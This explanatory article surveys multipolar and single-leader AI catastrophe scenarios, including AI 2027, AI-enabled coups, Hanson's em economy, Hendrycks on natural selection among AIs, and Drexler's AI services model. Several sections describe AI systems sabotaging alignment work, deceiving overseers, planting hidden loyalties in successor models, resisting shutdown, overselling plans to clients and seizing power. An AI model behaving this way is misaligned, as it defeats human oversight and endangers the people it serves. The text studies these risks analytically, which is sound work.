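# Multipolar AI scenarios and the catastrophes they warn of

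## Many developers or one leader: the two kinds of scenario

A multipolar AI scenario is a forecast in which several or many actors have comparably capable AI and none can impose its will on the rest. A unipolar, or single-leader, scenario is a forecast in which one project, company, state or AI system gains enough of a lead to decide the outcome for everyone. Researchers use both kinds to think through how advanced AI might end in catastrophe. Those who expect a single leader worry about its goals, while those who expect many actors worry about what they will do to one another, or where they will collectively drift as each pursues its own interests.

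The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the distinction with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which examines what would follow if someone built a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, cites the book and defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

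Much of Bostrom's argument depends on whether a lead is large enough to be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 is a natural example, but it fits awkwardly. The United States did not use the monopoly to dominate the world, and its few bombs might not have beaten a Soviet Union that had just survived losing a large part of its territory and army.

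An actor with such an advantage could form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A dictator or a machine could be a singleton, as could a democratic world republic or even a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. The term describes the political order that results, while "unipolar" describes how the contest over AI goes. A multipolar world could therefore still end in a singleton, for instance by treaty.

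Whether a lead becomes decisive depends a good deal on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts decades, a rival a few months behind can copy the leader, hire its staff and catch up. If it lasts months, a lead of the same size may be enough time to discover most of what there is to discover. The essay *Paths to singleton* allows for either a singleton or a stable multipolar outcome, but treats only the singleton as almost certain to last once it exists.

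An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can occur with any number of actors, and it can affect one system or many.

### Many of what?

Whether a forecast has many actors or one depends on what is counted: developers, who train AI models; deployers, who use them in a business, agency or army; the AI systems themselves; or states. The same forecast can have many of one kind and only one of another.

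Suppose one company trains a model and a million firms use it to answer customers and set prices. There is then one developer and a million deployers. A flaw in the model appears at every firm on the same day, but each firm's managers decide separately how far to rely on it. Running models at scale is already a separate business from training them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts models for other firms, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026. That was twice the daily volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March.

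AI systems are harder to count, because whether copies of a model amount to one AI or many depends on how they are connected. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, describes 300,000 copies of one model, Agent-4, working inside one company. It treats the copies as a single actor because they share their aims far more closely than the staff of any human organisation and no individual copy minds being shut down. In one branch of the story, the company locks the copies' shared memory, so they have to write to each other in English over the office chat. The copies, by then half a million, can no longer agree on a cover story, and investigators who question them separately catch them in contradictions.

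Governments complicate the distinction between many developers and one leader, because a country may have several rival developers and still have one government that can overrule any of them. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the United States put Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, under export controls in June 2026, three days after its release. A government can also merge its country's developers, as China's does in *AI 2027*. That scenario has one dominant company inside the United States and a close contest between the United States and China, so it could fit under either heading. It is included here because of what happens inside the company.

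### The misaligned successor in "AI 2027"

Writers on multipolar scenarios contrast them with two single-leader scenarios. In one, a misaligned AI takes over from inside the leading lab, and in the other, a person takes over with the help of an obedient AI.

*AI 2027* describes the misaligned lab in unusual detail. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They present the scenario as one of many possible futures. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added that when they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

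OpenBrain, an invented company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, bets on building AI that does AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent. Agent-2, in January 2027, triples the pace, and OpenBrain keeps the model to itself. By March it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirty times. Progress only quadruples, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain, but this still extends OpenBrain's lead. In July the trailing American companies come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and they press the government to slow OpenBrain down, without success.

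OpenBrain's staff cannot write goals into a model directly, so they train it, watch what it does and patch whatever looks wrong. They can reliably reward honesty only where they can check the answer. When Agent-3 fabricates data less often, they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human, and its copies together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its training rewarded success at tasks and the appearance of honesty, and its drives fit those rewards rather than the company's written principles. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must. Agent-4 has the job of designing the next model, Agent-5, and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of trying to escape.

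OpenBrain notices warning signs. The older Agent-3, which helps to oversee its successor, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI pursue the intended goals) when random noise is added to them, which suggests that the model may have been sabotaging that work on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that the task gives no reason for. The evidence is circumstantial, but a leaked memo makes it public, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the project. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the committee votes six to four in October to keep using Agent-4 despite the warning signs.

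Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins autonomy by being the best adviser officials have ever had and by keeping evidence against it from reaching them. Humans probably lose their last chance to keep control at the end of 2027. Agent-5 later merges with its Chinese counterpart, and the resulting system expands its factories until people are in the way. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

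Much of this is guesswork, as the AI Futures Project admits. It thinks it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4. The plot depends heavily on automated research speeding itself up enough to turn a lead of months into a decisive one. It also requires the other American companies to stay too far behind to matter. The same team's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that condition and gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

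### The obedient AI and the coup

*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee votes six to four the other way. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build less capable models whose reasoning they can read. The President then protects OpenBrain's lead by giving it most of the computing power of the five trailing American companies, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. The AI now follows the orders of a small group of people, and a few members of that group begin to fantasise about taking over the world.

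That temptation is the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. It argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse, and that AI that can do their jobs removes the need to persuade them. A head of state could press for military robots that put his commands above the law, and a crisis would make it easier to get them. The army need not be fully automated, because historically a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

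A parliament or a court can at least object to open loyalty of this kind, but Forethought also describes secret loyalties. In its scenario, the head of a leading lab replaces the research staff with AI that obeys him, then tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on until it reaches systems that the army buys. Even without military deployment, a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

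An invented case in the study combines these elements. In 2030 the United States centralises its AI work in "Project Prometheus" under a Dr Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. No outside body can find it, because none has AI as good as his. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

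Prometheus is a sole project, and Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when there is only one. With several comparable developers, one could inspect another's models, and an army could buy from more than one supplier. The danger would still be serious, because a president could demand personally loyal robots from three suppliers as easily as from one.

The coup also differs from the OpenBrain plot in that it depends on alignment working, at least well enough for the AI to obey Reeves, whereas Agent-4 is dangerous because alignment failed. A usurper might be mistaken about the AI's obedience, and Forethought allows for a coup that succeeds until the AI behind it, misaligned all along, seizes power.

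### Where the cause lies

The catastrophe in *AI 2027* comes from the goals of one system, and in the coup scenario it comes from the ambition of one person or a small group. In both, competition adds pressure to decisions that somebody could have made differently. It helps explain why the committee in *AI 2027* votes to continue and why an army in the coup scenario might buy robots it has not vetted properly. *AI 2027* has two endings, and which one occurs depends on how two members of the ten-person committee vote.

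Multipolar scenarios attribute catastrophe to competition itself, or to the sum of many separate, defensible choices, rather than to the decisions of one group. A company that would like to test its model for another month releases it now because a rival is about to release its own. A ministry hands its casework to AI because that is cheaper, and the next ministry does the same. If a wiser person ran any one of these organizations, it would lose customers or budget, and the general direction would hardly change. The catastrophe could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

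Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes this distinction a formal dimension of risk called "polarity". Single-agent harm comes from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of one AI. Multi-agent harm comes from interactions between agents, and nobody can trace it to a single one. This division is useful but does not quite match the one between many-developer and one-leader scenarios. Chin classes an attack with chemical or biological weapons as single-agent, which is fair for any particular attack. But a forecast of misuse by many people is still multipolar, because the danger it describes is the number of people who could mount such an attack.

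Bostrom saw dangers both with and without a singleton. A world without one may be unable to stop arms races, or evolutionary pressures that favour whatever spreads best over what anyone values. With a bad singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket", and no competitor can overtake it, no neighbour can intervene, and its people have nowhere to emigrate to. The proposed remedies conflict. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary, but to someone who mainly fears the race, a single well-governed project looks like the way to end it.

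### The frontier in December 2026

In early December 2026 several companies share the frontier, and which of them comes first depends on the test. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's capabilities index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), with both companies at about 174 points (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra leads alone on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Users who vote blind on the website Arena prefer Google, though such votes measure taste more than ability. In Arena's overall ranking for 16 to 22 November, versions of Gemini 4 took the first three places, Meta came fourth, Fable 5.2 seventh, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Open-weight models, whose trained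 parameters anyone can download and alter, are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For hacking ability the lag is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These rankings cover only released models, so they cannot show how large a lead any company holds in private. Parekh notes that OpenAI has a stronger model in house.

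## Economies of copied minds

The most detailed multipolar forecast, Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), is older than today's AI models and assumes a different technology. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, supposes that the first machines to match humans will be whole brain emulations, or "ems", made by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An em has the mental habits and style of the person scanned. Making one requires powerful computers, detailed scans and good models of brain cells, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks. Hanson expected ems within about a century, and he used textbook economics to work out what would follow if markets stayed competitive and lightly regulated.

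Because an em is software, a firm can train one and then run a million copies. Running a copy faster costs proportionally more, but a typical em still thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. Most ems are "spurs", copies made to work for a few hours and then end or retire. All the copies of one person form a clan, which employers know by a single name and which acts as a unit in finance and politics. Employers want copies of the best workers, so most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Hanson describes many rival clans, firms and cities, and thinks it quite unlikely that an AI from one of them would suddenly take over the world.

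In Hanson's world, the em economy doubles every few weeks because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today, raising and training a second workforce takes a society much longer than building a second factory takes a company. Hanson bases his estimate on how long today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass, and on how growth sped up from foraging to farming to industry, though three eras are little evidence for a trend. The whole age might last only a year or two, but to an em running at the typical speed that would feel like a thousand years or more.

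### Why wages fall to the price of hardware

Suppose a job pays 60,000 dollars a year, and the hardware for an em that can do it rents for 6,000. Whoever runs the first copy makes a profit of 54,000 dollars a year, so they have good reason to run another. To find work for the second copy, its owner offers to do the job for 50,000. Somebody else offers 40,000. A new copy is worth running as long as the job pays more than 6,000, so copies multiply until the wage falls close to 6,000.

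Strong demand for workers does not stop wages from falling, because employers can keep making copies until they have enough. Even if they want a hundred times as many workers at the lower wage, the copying goes on a little longer and ends at the same wage. Demand can raise human wages for decades because it takes about twenty years to produce another adult.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage has to cover the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. The training share soon becomes small, since 10,000 copies can repay a training cost of 300,000 dollars with 30 dollars each. The extra amount is harder to estimate, because a clan without a close rival can hold out for more. Once ems of about a thousand different people are competing, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a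 factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that allows wages of up to about 24,000 dollars.

If the price of hardware halves every year, the wage falls with it, from 6,000 dollars to 3,000 after one year, 1,500 after two, 750 after three and less than 200 after five. The em is no worse off, since hardware is most of what it has to pay for, but a human has to buy food. Someone who needs 5,000 dollars a year to stay alive could just manage on 6,000 but not on 3,000. If the em also does twice as much work in a year as the human, an employer will pay the human only half the em's wage. Cheap labour would make many goods cheaper too, but food and housing depend on land and energy, which Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* identifies as the likely constraints in the long run, because investment cannot expand them. A person with no savings would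 then live on charity or state support.

A person with savings might be very rich. If 1,000 dollars kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would grow to about 4 million in a year. Hanson expects human holdings to grow fast but more slowly than the economy, so the human share of the world's wealth would fall. He advises people to move their assets away from dependence on wages. In an exchange at Econlib, Bryan Caplan, his colleague and frequent critic, summarised their shared conclusion that intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence, while humans would consume far more because they own land, capital and large numbers of robots.

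Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher, but em work can move to another jurisdiction as easily as a file can. He thinks a worldwide limit on copying would work, but it would need strong surveillance that would be hard to manage.

### Bostrom's darker reading

Hanson calls these wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The chapter on multipolar scenarios in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts from the same economics but is much less optimistic about what happens to humans. It compares them to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more valuable before cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s.

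Humans, unlike horses, own capital and can vote. Bostrom grants that this could make everyone rich, and that even one country might be able to support the whole world's population with a share of its income no larger than many countries now spend on foreign aid. But many people have nothing to invest. In Denmark and Sweden, about 30 per cent report negative wealth. Population growth is another problem. If the state guarantees an income to every new person or copy, the groups that multiply fastest take a growing share until everyone is back at subsistence. Without that guarantee, only families that save and have few children stay rich. *Superintelligence 18*, a post written for a reading group on the book, considers mass human poverty possible but not especially likely, because people would have to lose much of their property or multiply enormously.

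Ten years earlier, Bostrom (2004) described a more disturbing possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which uploaded minds buy in mental skills instead of keeping their own. An upload might, for example, use a specialist module for its accounts and no longer need to know arithmetic. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so minds break up into standard parts. An upload that insists on doing its own thinking gradually loses out to more efficient competitors. The outcome could be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious, and so nobody benefits.

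In his second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have lost humour, love, games and art, because uninterrupted drudgery earns more. One objection is that evolution produced these apparently useless things, often as signals that are hard to fake, as when a peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to grow it. Bostrom answers that minds which reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and that an auditor who can inspect a mind directly gives better proof of its quality than a poem does.

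People who value leisure and consciousness could try to preserve them with their own money. Bostrom gives three reasons this might not be enough. Stronger competitors might rob them, openly or by influencing legislation. Their values, or those of their descendants, might drift. And if everybody wants minds with these traits to exist in the distant future but each person's contribution is negligible, everybody will leave the expense to others. He suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds worth having, but a country that adopted these policies alone would fall behind its rivals. He concludes that only a singleton could control the process, so preventing this catastrophe would require ending multipolarity.

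Bostrom presents this scenario as a reason for doubt about progress, and says he does not know whether it is the default outcome. The argument's weakest step is its assumption that human-like minds are inefficient. A mathematics module may work well only with the language and planning modules it developed alongside, in which case whole minds would remain competitive.

### Hanson's defence

Hanson does not think he has described a catastrophe. Ems are poor only in the sense that they must work most of the time to pay for their existence. They need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They are copies of people about as accomplished as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state, and since productive people tend to be happier, he expects most ems to find their lives worth living. Their great number also counts in the scenario's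 favour for anyone who judges a future by how many good lives it contains.

He also suspects the distaste is parochial. Foragers despised the life of farmers, and farmers often despised industrial life. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares readers who reject the em world to parents thinking of disowning a child, and asks them to study the child's life in detail first. He concedes that someone who does this and still rejects the em world may not be wrong.

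Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked part of humanity, and might as well pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's chapters on em love affairs and religion would then describe the wrong population. Caplan meant to show that ems would differ little from other AI, but his objection also brings Hanson's world closer to Bostrom's. If employers can choose among a thousand personalities and adjust each one a little, every trait that takes up working time is at risk. Hanson answers that engineers will understand brains too poorly to remove whole human capacities, although he expects weaker inclinations towards art, sex and parenting. The disagreement is therefore largely about how easily a mind can be edited, which matters a good deal for AI that isn't copied from a brain.

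### Selection among AI products

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, extends the argument to AI in general. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of them requires genes, and web browsers meet all three. Chrome spread, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

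AI products also meet these conditions, though not equally well. Inheritance is the clearest case, since developers copy models exactly and reuse architectures and data when they train new ones. Sales figures show that products differ in success. Variation is more doubtful because a million copies of one developer's model vary far less than a million animals, although firms adapt models to their own tasks and militaries want different things from advertisers. Selection can still act on the differences between developers, versions and instructions.

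Which AI traits spread depends on who selects them. Farmers have bred cattle for docility and parents pay more for a safe car seat, so buyers of AI might likewise reward honesty and obedience. Hendrycks fears that less desirable traits will spread instead. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to earn more. An AI that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to stop. He calls such behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. As months pass without visible errors, firms drop their checks to save money, and human choice has less influence on which systems survive.

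Biologists describe the balance between these forces with the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it applies outside biology:

change in average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / average w

Here z is the trait, w is how many successors a variant leaves, and Δz is how much the trait differs between the successors and the original. Cov is the covariance, so the first term measures whether variants with more of the trait leave more successors. E is the average, and the second term covers any change in the trait from one version to the next, including deliberate correction.

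Suppose half of all AI systems cut legal corners, and that these systems leave 20 per cent more successors than the honest ones. With no correction, their share rises to 55 per cent after one round and 86 per cent after ten. If developers find and fix one in ten of the corner-cutters each round, the share settles at 40 per cent. If they fix more than one in six, it shrinks towards zero. The figures are invented, but they show that selection can lead to different outcomes even when Lewontin's conditions are met. The outcome depends on whether developers can detect and remove a bad trait faster than it spreads.

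Developers can do this for visible faults, but Hendrycks's argument is most persuasive about hidden ones, because training rewards a system for seeming useful and truthful to people who may know less than it does. He also cites IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The deep learning systems that displaced such programs are stronger and far more opaque. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence of selection for selfishness, since developers dropped the old methods mainly because they could not do the work.

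### Value erosion

A bad trait can also spread through organisations, even when no AI is flawed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, calls this value erosion. His first example in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) is safety corner-cutting, in which a developer in a race spends less on safety than it would without rivals. He argues more generally that contestants in an intense contest have a reason to sacrifice anything people value, such as privacy or relative equality, if it reduces performance. Dafoe (2022) adds a case from Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared to tell Congress that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese firms.

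The common objection is that human life has improved over centuries of competition. Dafoe replies that the improvement is recent. Farming did not obviously make people better off, but industrial machinery did, because it made human labour more productive and because states that wanted wealth and power needed educated, cooperative citizens. AI could end that arrangement if it replaces more labour than it assists and lets governments rule without popular support. That could easily lead to the loss of human influence over institutions, the subject of "Gradual disempowerment". Dafoe's reply weakens the inference from past progress, though it does not prove that erosion will happen. He also notes that a slow process gives people time to notice and coordinate, unless it is so slow that nobody is alarmed.

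### AI that nobody copied from a brain

Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human ability, which now looks wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the best models did little better than chance on hard science questions in early 2023 and outscored doctoral-level experts two years later, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson still holds his view. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed human-level AI on a scale of the next thousand years and contrasted exponential growth in computing power with steady growth in automation. He was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

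The wage argument applies to any workers that are cheap to copy and can replace humans, whether they are ems or language models, but how soon it applies may depend on the technology. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that ems threaten nearly all jobs at once because they resemble humans so closely, whereas humans and very different machines would each be better at many jobs. Language models are similarly uneven, better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The economist Anton Korinek, in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, says wages will probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then collapse.

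Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, is more hopeful. In the talk *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he argues from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, that many jobs will still need humans. The principle ensures that humans have something to sell, but not that it will pay well. If an AI that costs 750 dollars a year to run can do any job twice as well as a person, the person's work is worth 375 dollars a year. Cowen's forecast therefore depends on there being enough work that AI cannot do, or that customers want a human to do.

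Living on capital looks less secure for humans if the copied minds are AIs rather than the ems in Hanson's version. He compares humans in the em age to retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. Ems retire too, so a law that let others seize human savings would threaten their own. An AI that doesn't need to save for old age would lack this reason to protect human savings. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans may not stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they own all the capital at the start. How well humans do also depends heavily on alignment. Bostrom observes that people whose AI reliably served them could have it manage their savings and earn as much as any machine, while people without such help would own a shrinking share of the economy.

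Clans, spurs and em religion do not carry over to AI that does not emulate a human brain. Neither does most of Hanson's moral defence, which relies on ems being people who enjoy their lives. If the AI that replaces human workers feels nothing, its low pay harms nobody, but its vast numbers no longer count in the scenario's favour. Developers can also alter such AI far more freely than Hanson thought ems could be altered. This lets them remove dangerous traits between versions, but a competitor can just as easily remove valuable traits that are unprofitable.

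## Superintelligence as a market of specialised services

Hanson's economy runs on copies of whole minds, but Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that advanced AI need not resemble a mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an economy of comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, designing a bridge or looking for faults in someone else's design. The system works with limited time and computing power, delivers a result and stops. As developers add services, the collection comes to cover every task a human can do, at a superhuman level, although no single system pursues long-term goals of its own.

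In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that can do whatever humans can. He avoided "AGI" because people who hear it imagine an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. The economy he describes includes agents, but as products that customers buy for particular jobs.

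### How AI research automates itself

In *AI 2027*, progress keeps accelerating because one company's model designs its own successor. Drexler thinks progress could be just as fast without any system improving itself. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, searching for better network designs, writing benchmarks and designing chips. By 2017, researchers were already using AI to search for network designs and training algorithms. Each tool helps people build the next one faster. If AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over these jobs too, and the cycle speeds up until basic research needs hardly any human labour.

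A developer improves the products of this research by pooling the experience of every copy in use, training a new version and testing it before release. The products do not go on learning by themselves. A thousand self-driving cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and the developer spreads the cost of training across all of them.

Drexler thinks people can oversee the research without slowing it down if they set its objectives and monitor its output instead of carrying out steps themselves. He expects the algorithms and components that basic research produces to have little direct effect on the world until somebody builds them into an application, and he wants people closely involved at that stage. *AI 2027* challenges the assumption that basic research has little direct effect, since Agent-4 becomes dangerous while it is still a research tool.

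He expects services to stick to their tasks because optimisation narrows a system. A developer who rewards fast, accurate translation also penalises computing spent on anything else, so a well-optimised component has "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is persuasive for translation but less so for a task such as running a company, where acquiring money and influence is part of doing the job well.

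### A factory, service by service

Drexler illustrates his model with engineering design, and the same scheme fits a factory. Suppose a company wants to make heat pumps. A conversational service asks the managers what they want to build and how much they can spend. Another turns their answers into a formal specification, with limits on emissions and on risks to workers. Design services generate and simulate thousands of layouts, while rival services look for faults. The managers choose from a shortlist that sets out the costs, benefits and risks of each option. Once the factory opens, other services schedule production, buy parts and decide when to stop a machine for repairs.

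People approve the specification, the layout and any major change of plan, but not each movement of a robot arm, because a person would be too slow. Drexler expects this division to last. Competition pushes people to give machines control of tactical decisions, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but strategic decisions leave more time to think. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a manager in a hurry can pick one by instinct. Drexler also considers human approval part of the service, since the purpose of a design is to give people what they want.

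How long managers continue to check plans depends on how much the check slows them down. Suppose that revising the production plan takes ten hours, eight for the services to draw it up and two for a manager to read it. Dropping the check would save a fifth of the time. Then better services cut the eight hours to six minutes. The check now takes up 95 per cent of the time, and a competitor that skips it can revise its plan 21 times while this factory revises its plan once. Gwern Branwen makes the same argument about trading programs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human overseer causes half the delay, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

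So the managers stop reading the weekly plan, and later stop reviewing suppliers. The purchasing service, which its developer optimised for price and delivery, switches to a supplier that dumps solvents in a river. The maintenance service, optimised to keep equipment running, postpones the inspection of a pressure vessel. Both services do well on their own measures, and nobody is responsible for what those measures leave out.

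Eventually the owners notice that the chief executive never improves on the AI's advice. They connect the planning service to all the others and tell it to maximise shareholder value. The factory now has the open-ended agent that the division into services was supposed to prevent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, describes this last step in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He reports that Drexler agrees this step is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

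### The risks Drexler keeps

Drexler does not regard a service economy as safe. Even an AI adviser with no power to act can do harm if its training rewards persuasion. Suppose it can honestly propose a plan worth 10 to the client, which the client accepts 50 per cent of the time, or oversell a plan worth 7, which the client accepts 90 per cent of the time. If developers score the AI on average results, the honest plan scores 5 and the oversold one 6.3, so the AI learns to oversell. Drexler would score each plan only on what happens if the client adopts it. The honest plan then scores 10 and the oversold one 7, and the AI gains nothing by manipulating the client.

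This corrects the training, but customers may still prefer the adviser that flatters them. Drexler expects competition to favour such systems, much as it already favours news stories that spread whether or not they are true. People would welcome many of the products that harm them, which makes this risk hard to regulate.

Other services would harm people who never bought them. Criminals can also use expert help, and an application useful to one country may threaten another's security. Drexler also warns that interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

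Somebody might also build a dangerous agent on purpose. A market that can develop any service can develop a general agent with open-ended goals, and Drexler thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He proposes preparing for this by using existing superhuman services to design defences, test them against simulated attacks and give them far more resources than any newcomer would have.

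That plan requires powerful services to arrive some time before the first dangerous agent. Drexler expects they will, because he thinks services can grow out of existing methods, whereas a unified, self-improving agent needs conceptual breakthroughs. But if a hobbyist can make an agent by connecting a planning service to a few others, there may be almost no time to prepare.

The model does not guarantee a multipolar world either. Drexler notes that if research accelerates and each company keeps its best tools to itself, wide gaps could open between companies, leaving one with the strongest abilities. That company might then own most of the important services. Its AI would still be a collection of specialised services, as Drexler describes, but its executives would be as well placed to seize power as those in the coup scenarios.

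### Would agents outperform tools?

The dispute over whether AI should act or only advise predates Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but a person still does the driving.

Branwen replies that people want a job done rather than advice on how to do it, so a tool loses customers to an agent that does the whole job. Human supervisors also gradually contribute less. In advanced chess, where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves, but players later picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

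Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source. An agent can also refrain from acting when acting doesn't help, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This is a good reason to expect agents, but it does not show that they will have goals that outlast their tasks. Drexler's services already include agents with limited goals.

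Ngo mainly objects to the division into services. Powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo's example is writing the critique itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed during the writing and drew on broad background knowledge. It is unclear how several services could have shared that work. Humans also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so one system that learns new tasks quickly may be more efficient than many specialists. And if a separate service coordinates the specialists over long projects, it may need so much planning ability that it becomes the kind of agent people were worried about.

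Another critic, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, argues that training a whole system end to end tends to work better than assembling separately trained parts. Training in a sufficiently complex environment might also produce a long-term planner because planning succeeds there. Shah still sees some safety value in separation. Suppose one service spends an hour making a plan and another carries out the next step. Neither needs long-term goals, but the plan might still involve acquiring resources or deceiving anyone likely to interfere. The danger would then lie in the plan, which people can at least read before they approve it.

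Drexler thinks the unified agent looks simpler only because its complexity is hidden. It would still need to translate, design, test and plan, and combining these functions in one opaque system would remove the points at which people can inspect them. He accepts end-to-end training as a good way to build components. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes an essay from four years after the report, in which Drexler wrote that he took it for granted that concerns about agents were important. He wanted researchers to consider systems composed of many parts as well.

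### What developers have built since

The leading products of 2025 and 2026 are general models that work as agents. A programmer gives a task to a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and the agent reads files, runs commands and searches the web until it has finished. It may also give parts of the task to other agents.

Drexler's clearest mistake was about specialisation. In 2019 he thought it implausible that the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving was to train a single undifferentiated system, because AI had trouble transferring what it learned even between similar games. What AI learned from vast amounts of text turned out to transfer much better. A single general model can now work on problems in chip design, law and biology. Drexler partly anticipated the reason, since he expected a good translation service to benefit from deep knowledge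 of psychology, history and chemistry.

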